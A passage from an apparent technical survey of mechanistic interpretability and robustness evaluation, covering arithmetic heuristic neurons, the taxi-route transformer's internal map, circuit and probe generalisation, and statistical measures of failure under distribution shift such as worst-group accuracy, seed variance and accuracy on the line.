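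Even within the circuit, most neurons are unnecessary. Keeping about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. About 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations are unique to that operation.

### A bag of heuristics

To find out what these neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each one's activity for every pair of operands. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the number tokens in that range. Others responded when an operand or result fell in a certain range, left a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or matched a certain pattern of digits, or when the two operands were equal. Nikankin and colleagues call each of these rules a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics".

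An invented example shows how such rough rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose 226 − 68 activates three neurons. One adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 165, and the third to every number ending in 8. The right answer, 158, gets three points, and no other number gets more than two. If the neuron for the last digit fails to fire, 158 ties with the other fifteen numbers from 150 to 165.

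Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons automatically. For each neuron and rule, they compared the problems that activated the neuron most with the problems to which the rule applies, and assigned the neuron to the rule if the overlap was above 60%. This classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. A neuron could match several rules, and the researchers had drawn up the list of rules by looking at neurons, so the 91% alone does not show that these rules produce the answers. Two ablation experiments tested whether they do.

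In one experiment, researchers switched off all the neurons assigned to a single rule. They then tested the model on problems it had answered correctly when intact, 100 where the rule applied and 100 where it did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% where the rule applied, and usually fell less on the other problems. The drop was only partial because each answer depends on several rules and some neurons do not fire on every problem their rule covers.

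In the other experiment, they took one problem at a time, used its operands and answer to work out which rules applied, and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models they studied, switching off 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is the stronger of the two results, because they used the classification to predict which neurons each answer would depend on.

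Nikankin and colleagues also checked Pythia's published training checkpoints for an earlier method that the heuristics might have replaced, and found no sign of one. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and the same ablation already impaired arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint where the model performed it well.

### Why some answers are wrong

Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the model's errors. The bag might contain too few rules for some problems. Or the rules might be present but promote the right answer too weakly, because a neuron fails to fire when it should or boosts the right number too little. They compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules was not the cause. But on those problems, the neurons contributed less in total to the right answer's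 score.

The difference was slight and the samples were small. The comparison also covers only the right answer, but in the invented example, 158 could lose either because its own score is too low or because 168's is too high. A more direct test would be to correct the neurons' activity on failed problems and check whether the model then answers correctly.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) came close to running this test in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They gave three Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) the same arithmetic problems written as bare symbols, Python code and short stories. They identified the important neurons separately for each format and found a small set shared by all three. The overlap was greatest when they kept the top 50–100 neurons per layer. They then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the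 shared neurons' activity at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the wrong answers, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model has a shared circuit whose state causes these failures. This fits the earlier finding that the right neurons are present but do too little. However, the copied activity comes from layers where the answer can already be read at the last token, so the patch may only have delivered a finished answer. The original error could be much earlier, for instance if the model picked the wrong numbers out of the story.

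### A rival account of the same arithmetic

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models do add with an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. In these models, the activations for a number $a$ closely fit a generalised helix:

$$h_a = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\big]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

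where $C$ is a fitted matrix. Each period $T$ works like a clock face. On the clock with period 10, 27 is seven tenths of the way round and 35 is five tenths of the way round. Adding the two gives twelve tenths, which is the same position as two tenths, so the last digit is 2. The clock with period 100 gives 62, and the linear term distinguishes 62 from 162. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that attention heads bring the two helices to the last token in GPT-J, that MLP layers 14–18 combine them, and that later layers read out the answer.

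They tested this by patching the fitted helix into the model in place of the real activations for $a$. At the best layer, the real activations raised the right answer's score by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix was less effective on some other tasks, such as integer division, where a general-purpose compression of the activations worked better.

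The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A network might use a neuron that is active when a result ends in 8 to read the clock with period 10, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also model individual neurons with helices. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features exist but consider them part of a larger mixture. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

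The bag of heuristics is currently more useful for explaining errors. The clock algorithm would always give the right answer if the network executed it exactly, but GPT-J got only 80.5% of these sums right. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments used only sums that the model answered correctly, so they cannot show what went wrong with the others. All of these experiments also require an older open model to answer in one token, so they do not show how current models do arithmetic when they can reason at length or run code.

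### The taxi transformer and its tangled map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a list of the origin, the destination and the moves between them, such as north or south-west. The networks learned to predict the next move without a map. The most accurate one, trained on random walks, produced legal moves 99% of the time.

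Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned the street map. In what was later called the stress test, they let it generate whole rides and drew the map that the rides implied. The map was a tangle of streets that do not exist. In the detour test, they forced the taxi off its preferred route three quarters of the time, and performance fell sharply. In the compression test, they took two routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination, and checked whether the network accepted the same continuations after both. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true map.

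Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's internal activations and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall mean, which gave one direction per intersection. They then read the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the intersections in held-out rides.

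The network also uses these directions. In 200 scenes where the taxi was one move from its destination, Beckmann and colleagues removed the direction for its current intersection and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move away. The network's next move was correct for the new position in 93% of scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with randomly chosen intersections.

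The model's activations also encode the streets. Passing an intersection's average activations straight to the output layer gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. On intersections held out from their training, linear probes correctly predicted which intersection a legal move leads to in 89.2% of cases.

To steer a taxi toward its destination, the network uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal moves more than 99% of the time, but for destinations 18–32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%.

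### Where the illegal moves come from

The network stores 4,516 intersections in superposition, with most of the variation in 244 dimensions, so activity that represents one intersection also partly activates others. The true intersection's signal has to stay well above this interference.

Beckmann and colleagues measure the strength $w$ of the true intersection's signal, which they call the "write", and treat the rest of the activity in these dimensions as noise. If a wrong intersection's direction has cosine similarity $c$ to the true one, the true signal alone contributes $cw$ to it. The wrong intersection then becomes the most active once noise adds more than $(1-c)w$ in its direction. In the worst failures, the median signal is 171 and the median similarity is 0.08, so noise of about 157 is enough. With a signal of 509, the level their repairs restore, the noise would have to reach about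 468.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides are like this, because those rides typically start 9 moves from the destination. Rides in the stress test typically start 32 moves away, and 5.4% of their states are this late and distant. Those states account for 57.4% of the illegal moves in the test. In this respect, the stress test is a subpopulation shift, since it makes a rare kind of example much more common.

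On the stress test, 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 of these moves and found four main types of failure.

| Type of failure | Share of illegal moves | What happens inside the network | Illegal-move probability removed by clearing the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection whose direction partly overlaps the true one becomes most active | 80% |
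| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is most active, but wrong ones still promote an illegal move | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | A wrong intersection with almost no overlap becomes most active | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | Late in a ride and far from the destination, a signal to stop appears and the noise is high | 74% |

The test samples each move at random from the network's probabilities, and nearly all the remaining illegal moves were unlucky draws. The boundaries between types are somewhat arbitrary. For example, a fatal slip counts as full corruption once the similarity falls to 0.2, but both may be stages of the same process. The repairs are better evidence for the explanation than the categories are. Beckmann and colleagues could also produce the fault deliberately by weakening the signal and adding noise in states where the network had correctly identified its location.

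### Affordance packing

Many slips do no immediate harm because intersections with the same set of legal moves tend to have similar directions. When the network confuses two such intersections, the next move is usually legal at both. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement of directions affordance packing. They divided the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's.

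This also gives the network time to recover. It works out its position mainly from its estimates over the previous moves, and those earlier estimates can correct a single bad one. When Beckmann and colleagues erased all the past estimates on rides of 27–34 moves, the accuracy of the decoded position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept the last six, it was 91.7%.

Packing limits the damage from slips but makes them harder to detect. A test that counts only illegal moves misses every slip between intersections with the same exits, so a network can be wrong about its position more often than it makes illegal moves.

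### Reinforcing the position signal

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the true intersection to the layer 11 activations after every move and repeated all three tests.

| Test | Original network | With the position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test, rides with only legal moves | 91.5% | 97.3% |
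| Detour test, rides that end at the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression test, score from 0 to 1 | 0.524 | 0.691 |

On the stress test, the intervention cut the share of rides with an illegal move from 8.5% to 2.7%, a reduction of about two thirds. On the detour test, it prevented only about a quarter of the failures, and 28.1% of rides still did not end at the destination. Some of those failures are unrelated to illegal moves. In a larger run of the original network, 10.7% of detour rides stopped in the wrong place. The give-up signal is also only partly explained, because suppressing it made the network less likely to stop but barely reduced illegal moves.

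The reinforcement works as a diagnostic test but is not a practical repair, because it relies on outside software that always knows the taxi's true position. It is also unclear why the position signal weakens. Changing only the destination from a nearby intersection to a distant one weakened the signal in 87% of cases, and Beckmann and colleagues do not know what purpose this serves. They suggest training on more rides that are both long and far from the destination. If the resulting network kept a strong position signal and made fewer illegal moves, that would be good evidence for their explanation.

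Two smaller networks, with 384 dimensions instead of 1,600, did better without any intervention, making only legal moves on 96.7% and 97.3% of stress rides. They had trained on about six times as much data, counting repeats, so their size may not be the reason.

### Two verdicts on one network

Vafa and colleagues inferred from the network's unreliable routes that its internal map was incoherent. This does not follow, because a driver with a perfect map will also make impossible turns if he loses track of where he is.

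A pair of routes passes the compression test only if the network gives a probability above 1% to every move in 30 continuations. If each continuation has 85 moves, that is 2,550 moves. If one move in a thousand fell below the threshold, independently of the others, the pair would pass only 8% of the time. In a sample of 146 pairs, 94 failed, but the network located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, and the failures came from errors on the long continuations that followed.

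The original verdict seems better supported for two other networks that Vafa and colleagues trained, one on shortest routes and one on slightly randomised shortest routes. Averaging reliably decoded 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network, but only 12.7% and 17.1% in these two, and probes for the streets also did badly. The method may explain part of the gap, because a trained probe decoded the shortest-route network's position much better than averaging did. Still, there is no comparable evidence of a faithful map in either network, although both have a working goal compass.

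Part of the disagreement is about what a "world model" is. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines it by a network's internals. Roughly, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can compute a simplified state of the world from the network's activations, but no function of that kind can compute it directly from the input. Under this definition, accurate behaviour is not enough, since a lookup table could play noughts and crosses perfectly without modelling the board. The random-walk network's position signal seems to meet the definition even though the network's routes go wrong.

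The two diagnoses suggest different fixes to a developer. A network with a wrong map needs training on the streets, while one that loses track of its position needs training on the kinds of ride where this happens. Someone who only wants a reliable route planner should still reject both networks.

A network can also contain both a good internal representation and a bag of heuristics. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers had found that its activations encode the state of the board. Then jylin, JackS, Karvonen and Rager argued in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) that it predicts legal moves using many heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, whereas in arithmetic no heuristic is likely to cover every possible result.

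### Whether a circuit explains new prompts

An explanation of a partial solution can also be incomplete. Nikankin and colleagues measured their score of 0.96 on problems of the same form as those they used to find the circuit, all of which the model had answered correctly. A different kind of prompt could require other components or make the same components behave differently.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on one of the best-known circuits. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 continues with "Mary". Earlier work had explained this with a circuit that lists the names, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. Nainani and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" in the middle of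 the prompt, so that both names appear twice. They also used a second type of prompt that repeats Mary's name once more. The circuit's method should fail on both types.

Performance here is the difference in log-probability between the right and the wrong name. Faithfulness is the circuit's difference divided by the whole model's.

| Prompt | Whole model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
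| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The whole model got worse on the new prompts but still preferred the right name. When Mary appeared twice, the difference was 2.118, so the model favoured "Mary" over "John" with odds of about 8 to 1. The circuit hardly got worse, although the method it supposedly carries out should have failed.

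Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. They replace every connection outside it with an average, which removes the paths that would carry information about Mary's repetition. The components that detect repeated names then receive this information only from John's second appearance, so the circuit always suppresses "John" and gets the right answer. In the intact model, the corresponding components instead divide their attention between the two repeated names.

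When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the new prompts, they found all the original components, plus some extra connections. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The components do generalise, but the explanation of what they do together did not hold on the new prompts. A faithfulness far above 1 is as much a warning as one far below it, since an accurate explanation should reproduce the model's difficulties as well as its successes.

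### Certified circuits

Circuits can also change when researchers use slightly different examples to find them. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to keep only the components that do not depend on the exact choice of examples. They delete each example with a fixed probability, search for a circuit in what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. They then keep only the components that appear in nearly all the resulting circuits.

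With a deletion probability $p$ and a required share of appearances $\tau$, the guarantee covers up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

added, removed or replaced examples. The idea is that a changed example can only affect a search if it escapes deletion. In their image experiments, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. One changed example is deleted in 60% of the searches, so it can affect at most 40% of them. A component that appeared in more than 95% would still appear in more than 55%, which is a majority. With two changed examples, the lower limit would fall to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one. Larger sets of examples allow more changes, up to 59 in the best case.

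The certified circuits were smaller, and the components they dropped often responded to incidental cues, such as hands and wrists for the class "digital watch". On a name-completion task like the one above, certified circuits matched the ordinary method's perfect accuracy with 58% fewer connections.

Some of the image results are less convincing evidence of better explanations. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94%, the ordinary circuits 60% and the full network only 7%. But each class has its own circuit, which Anani and colleagues test only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. A circuit that greatly outperforms its network also doesn't explain why the network fails, for the same reason as in the name-completion experiment. The guarantee covers which components the search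 selects after small changes to the examples, but not how accurately those components describe the network on new data.

### Probes and steering vectors on new data

A probe is also trained on examples, so it can rely on relations that hold only for those examples. In the taxi networks, Beckmann and colleagues trained probes on three quarters of the intersections and tested them on identifying the taxi's position at the rest. The probes were right more than 99% of the time on the networks trained on random walks, but only 50.3% and 33.2% of the time on the two trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. A test on new rides through the intersections used to train the probes could have missed this failure.

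Developers can also use a direction as a steering vector, adding it to a network's activations to change the output. Directions that are good for reading a property can be poor for steering. On the shortest-route network, a trained probe identified the position with 92.3% accuracy and simple averages with 53.9%. But when Beckmann and colleagues used the two kinds of direction to move the taxi, directions from the probe worked in 20.5% of scenes and those from the averages in 35.5%.

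Steering methods may also fail to transfer from one network to another. Beckmann and colleagues injected the direction for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked whether the direction for the next intersection became more active. In the large random-walk network, the correct direction was among the five whose activity rose most for about 93% of streets. In the two smaller networks, the figures were only 39.7% and 17.5%, although those networks navigated better and probes decoded their street connections well. During one training run, success on this test fell from 59.3% to 32.2% while the probe's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the artificial prompt, which supplies only one past position, became less suitable as the network learned to use its past positions differently. So if a steering vector stops working, that is weak evidence that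 the network has lost the information.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open problem how widely such findings generalise. Until researchers settle this question, a developer who plans to monitor or correct a network with a probe or steering vector should also test that tool on the shifted data, with whole sites, prompt formats or intersections left out of the tool's training data.

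## Measuring failure under distribution shift

Once a developer suspects a shortcut or a partial solution, the next step is to measure how much it harms performance and on which inputs. Five measures are common: average accuracy, worst-group accuracy, the gap between them, accuracy on a new domain, and the change in output when only the shortcut cue changes. Any of them can mislead when reported alone, and most are noisier than they appear in a table of results.

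### Average, worst group and gap

Average accuracy depends on the share of test examples in each group. Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 75% of landbirds on water, 72% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its average accuracy is 96.9% if each group is weighted by its share of the training set, but 86.2% on the test set, where each bird type is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. Averages from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers weight the groups the same way.

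Worst-group accuracy is 72% with either set of weights but, like any stratified score, it covers only the groups that somebody defined.

The gap between the two is the least useful of these numbers, because a network can narrow it by getting worse on the easy groups. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares ordinary classifiers with generative ones, which learn what the inputs of each class look like and pick the class that makes a given input most likely. The table shows three of the paper's results for classifying land use from satellite images, with the gaps calculated from those results.

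| Training method | In-distribution accuracy | Worst region, later years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 27.5% | 23.6 |
| Ordinary training with equal sampling of the classes | 39.3% | 26.1% | 13.2 |
| Generative classifier | 62.8% | 35.8% | 27.0 |

Ranking these methods by the gap exactly reverses their ranking by worst-region accuracy. On CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, the generative classifier cut the gap from 37.3 to 18.4 points. More than half of that reduction came from a fall in average accuracy, from 90.6% to 79.8%. The rest came from a rise in worst-group accuracy, from 53.3% to 61.4%. A reader needs both accuracies to distinguish these two changes.

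### Error bars on Waterbirds

For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent test images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The smallest groups in the Waterbirds test set have 642 images each. If a network scores 72% on one of these groups, the margin of error is 3.5 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68.5% to 75.5%. The validation set, which developers use to choose between networks, has only 133 waterbirds on each background, so the margin at the same accuracy is 7.6 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,900 images in the group.

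With only 133 validation images in the worst group, worst-group validation accuracy is a noisy way to choose a network. If two networks have true accuracies of 72% and 76% on this group and their errors are independent, the worse network will score higher about 23% of the time. In practice the errors overlap because both networks classify the same images. If exactly one network is right on 20% of the images, the worse network still scores higher about 15% of the time.

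Trying more settings also inflates the best validation score. If 20 networks all had a true accuracy of 72% and their errors were independent, the best validation score among them would average about 79%. The developer therefore needs a separate test set to estimate the chosen network's accuracy.

The worst-group score is also biased downwards because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a network's true accuracy is 72% on both waterbird groups, the lower of the two validation scores will average about 70%. A method that appears slightly worse on one small group may therefore have no real weakness there.

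### Changing only the cue

One group may be harder than another, so it also helps to report how often the model's answer changes when only the cue is changed. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call this contrastive evaluation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

One of their examples uses BERT, trained to score how similar two sentences are. They compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". A network that doesn't associate the profession with either gender should give the two pairs the same score on average, so the difference between the scores measures its reliance on gender. Repeating this for many professions shows whether the differences follow the actual share of women in each one.

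The share of changed answers can be zero even when the network is bad, since a rule that always answers "landbird" would also score zero. It can also understate reliance on the cue, because the network may keep the same label for an easy bird while its score for that label drops sharply. It is better to record the change in score too, and to report both measures with accuracy.

### Underspecification and random seeds

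D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The networks matched human similarity ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90, but their reliance on gender varied widely. The score differences followed the employment statistics closely in one network and much less closely in another.

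They call the cause underspecification: many different rules do equally well on the training and held-out data, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the model learns. They illustrate it with a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a transmission rate of 0.5 with 3.3 days. Both pairs therefore fit early case counts about equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 9%.

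The same thing happens with image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with identical settings and different seeds, then ran them on stress tests, which are test sets built to expose a particular weakness.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 |
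| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

On pixelated images, two runs of the same code typically differed in accuracy by nearly 3 points. Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of which runs would do well on the corrupted ones. A much larger network with extra pretraining varied less on pixelated images (0.8 points) but more on images with changed contrast (1.9 points), so scale had not removed the variation between runs.

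Some of the spread between seeds comes from small test groups. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on photographs from a new type of camera than on the standard test set, but there were only 287 new photographs and 3,712 standard ones. The difference remained in a test that allowed for the sample sizes (one-sided p = 0.007). For ten networks that classify skin conditions, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels between images to see how much spread chance alone would produce. The networks' results varied clearly more than that on only one of the four skin types examined.

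The number of seeds needed depends on how much scores vary between runs. If the standard deviation is 2.4 points, the 95% margin on the mean is about 3 points with five runs and 0.7 with 50. The mean describes the training procedure, so a developer who will deploy one particular network also has to run the stress tests on that network, which could score well below the mean.

Seeds also raise the bar for claiming that one method beats another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the seed variances $\delta_A^2$ and $\delta_B^2$ to the usual sampling error:

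$$SE^2 = SE_{\text{sampling}}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2.$$

If each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point across training runs, the difference between single runs of two methods has a standard error of 1.4 points, even with an infinite test set. The two runs would have to differ by 2.3 points for 95% confidence in the ranking. In simulations with realistic test sets, the difference had to exceed about 3 points. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a 6-point difference in classification accuracy wasn't enough.

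The 1-point figure is a rough guess based on medical imaging studies with 16 to 188 test cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets, though perhaps not within subgroups. When a training group is as small as the smallest one in Waterbirds, it would be unwise to assume that results vary less than this across seeds.

### WILDS and accuracy on a new domain

WILDS, by Koh and colleagues, is the usual benchmark for measuring accuracy on new domains. Its Camelyon17 dataset tests detection of tumour tissue in slides from a hospital absent from the training data, and iWildCam tests identification of animals photographed by new camera traps. In FMoW, the satellite task in the table above, networks train on images from 2002–2013 and are tested on images from 2016–2018, and the main metric is accuracy in the worst region. CivilComments tests accuracy on comments that mention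 different demographic groups.

The main advantage of WILDS over datasets of pasted birds is that its shifts are real. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that excel on synthetic tasks still show large drops in accuracy on WILDS. It also notes that DomainBed, an earlier benchmark that tested 14 training algorithms with the same procedure, traced most previously reported gains to inconsistent evaluation. A fair comparison on WILDS therefore has to use the same architecture, pretraining and rule for choosing a model for every method.

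The number of test images can make accuracy on a new domain look more certain than it is. Patches cut from the same slide share the same staining and the same patient. If $m$ patches come from each slide and the correctness of two patches from one slide has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ patches carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten slides, 1,000 patches from each and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 patches are worth about 99. And however many slides there are, one hospital is still a sample of one from all the hospitals that might use the model. Testing on several held-out hospitals and reporting each result is the only way to learn how much they differ.

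WILDS is also not designed to expose shortcuts. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark with controlled spurious correlations, notes that FMoW's test images are newer than its training images but don't reverse the correlations in the training data. Waterbirds and CelebA do break the training correlation, but they contain no new domains. A network could do well on both kinds of test and still fail in a new domain where the correlation is also reversed.

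### Accuracy on the line

A drop in accuracy on a new domain is, by itself, weak evidence that a network is unusually brittle, because any network might lose accuracy there. One way to judge is to compare the network with others that have the same in-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for more than 3,000 models by plotting each model's accuracy on shifted data against its in-distribution accuracy. They first converted both accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution, which maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2.

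On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.997 for a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 0.984 for FMoW. Older methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as neural networks. Training longer or on more data moved a model along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes of points in $d$ dimensions have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and noise of size $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu / (\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$. Let the shift multiply the means by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and also push the means in a random direction. In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the push hardly matters, and

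$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\, \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}),$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. With a slope of 0.7, in-distribution accuracies of 85%, 95% and 99% correspond to shifted accuracies of 76.6%, 87.5% and 94.8%.

Effective robustness is a model's height above this line. If a network scores 95% in-distribution and 91% on the shifted data, where the line predicts 87.5%, its effective robustness is 3.5 points. The measure helps in judging a repair because a method that only raises accuracy in general moves a network along the line, leaving its effective robustness unchanged. The generative classifiers of Li, Kumar and Pathak did better than ordinary classifiers on Waterbirds and FMoW but stayed on the same line. On CelebA and CivilComments they were above it.

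A network can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on the shifted data than a network with none. A network with 99% accuracy on the original data and 94.8% on the shifted data is on the line, so it has no effective robustness, yet it makes fewer errors on the shifted data than the network that scores 91%. Effective robustness also depends on which models define the line. On iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from those trained from scratch, so a pretrained network could look robust or ordinary depending on which line is used.

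The line is consistent with the results on random seeds. It was fitted to models whose accuracies differ by tens of points, whereas the 50 ResNet-50s differed by only tenths of a point on ordinary images. The line is therefore almost no help in predicting which of the 50 will be accurate on pixelated images.

### Where the line breaks

On Camelyon17, there is no precise linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new hospital. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. One suspected cause is that patches from the same slide are similar. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, filling the test set with near-copies of a few images increased the variation much more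 than doing the same to the training set.

The explanation for the line also assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the networks learned, which is false for a shortcut. If training puts weight on a cue and the shift reverses that cue, the shift pushes directly against $\theta$. The networks that rely most on the cue may then have the highest in-distribution accuracy and the lowest shifted accuracy.

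Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use this to criticize the benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. They still found the line in most of the leading datasets they audited, so good accuracy under shift on those datasets is poor evidence that a network avoids shortcuts. Things other than shortcuts can also break the line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

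In-distribution and shifted accuracy can also be strongly correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using data from several hospital systems, and tested them on data from another system. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.86. They then searched for a subset of images on which the correlation was as negative as possible, and found 55,000 images (77%) on which it was −0.60. On these images, models that were better in-distribution tended to be worse. They found similar subsets in WILDS, including 60,000 of the 146,722 images from one Camelyon17 hospital and 25,000 of the 52,823 comments in CivilComments.

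The search looks for negative correlations, so we should expect it to find some. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore measured the correlation on models that had not been used to choose the images. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. The reversal is therefore real, but its cause is less clear. A better model is more likely to contradict a wrong label, so a subset with many labelling errors could produce the same pattern. The near-zero result doesn't rule this out, because nearly every model fails on those images, which leaves little variation to correlate. The clinical description also barely distinguishes the subset, since 68% of its patients had a condition in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of all patients.

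Such a subset is a good place for a developer to look for a shortcut. The next test would be to change the suspected cue in the subset's images. Repeating the search on a new dataset would take a lot of compute, because the method needs hundreds or thousands of trained models, but Salaudeen and colleagues have published the subsets they found.

### Coverage along a difficulty axis

The measures above don't suit partial solutions very well, because there may be no cue to alter and no natural groups to compare. It is more informative to measure how accuracy changes with difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum or moves left in a taxi ride. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) provides an unusually clean example.

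In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 1,024 states, where actions lead from one state to another. In one kind of world, the order of two actions never matters, as with steps forward and to the right on an open floor. The network is never given this rule, but the rule and the moves in the training data together determine other moves that the network has never seen. Suppose that stepping forward from state 1 leads to state 0, stepping right from state 0 leads to state 2, and stepping right from state 1 leads to state 3. Then stepping forward from state 3 must lead to state 2.

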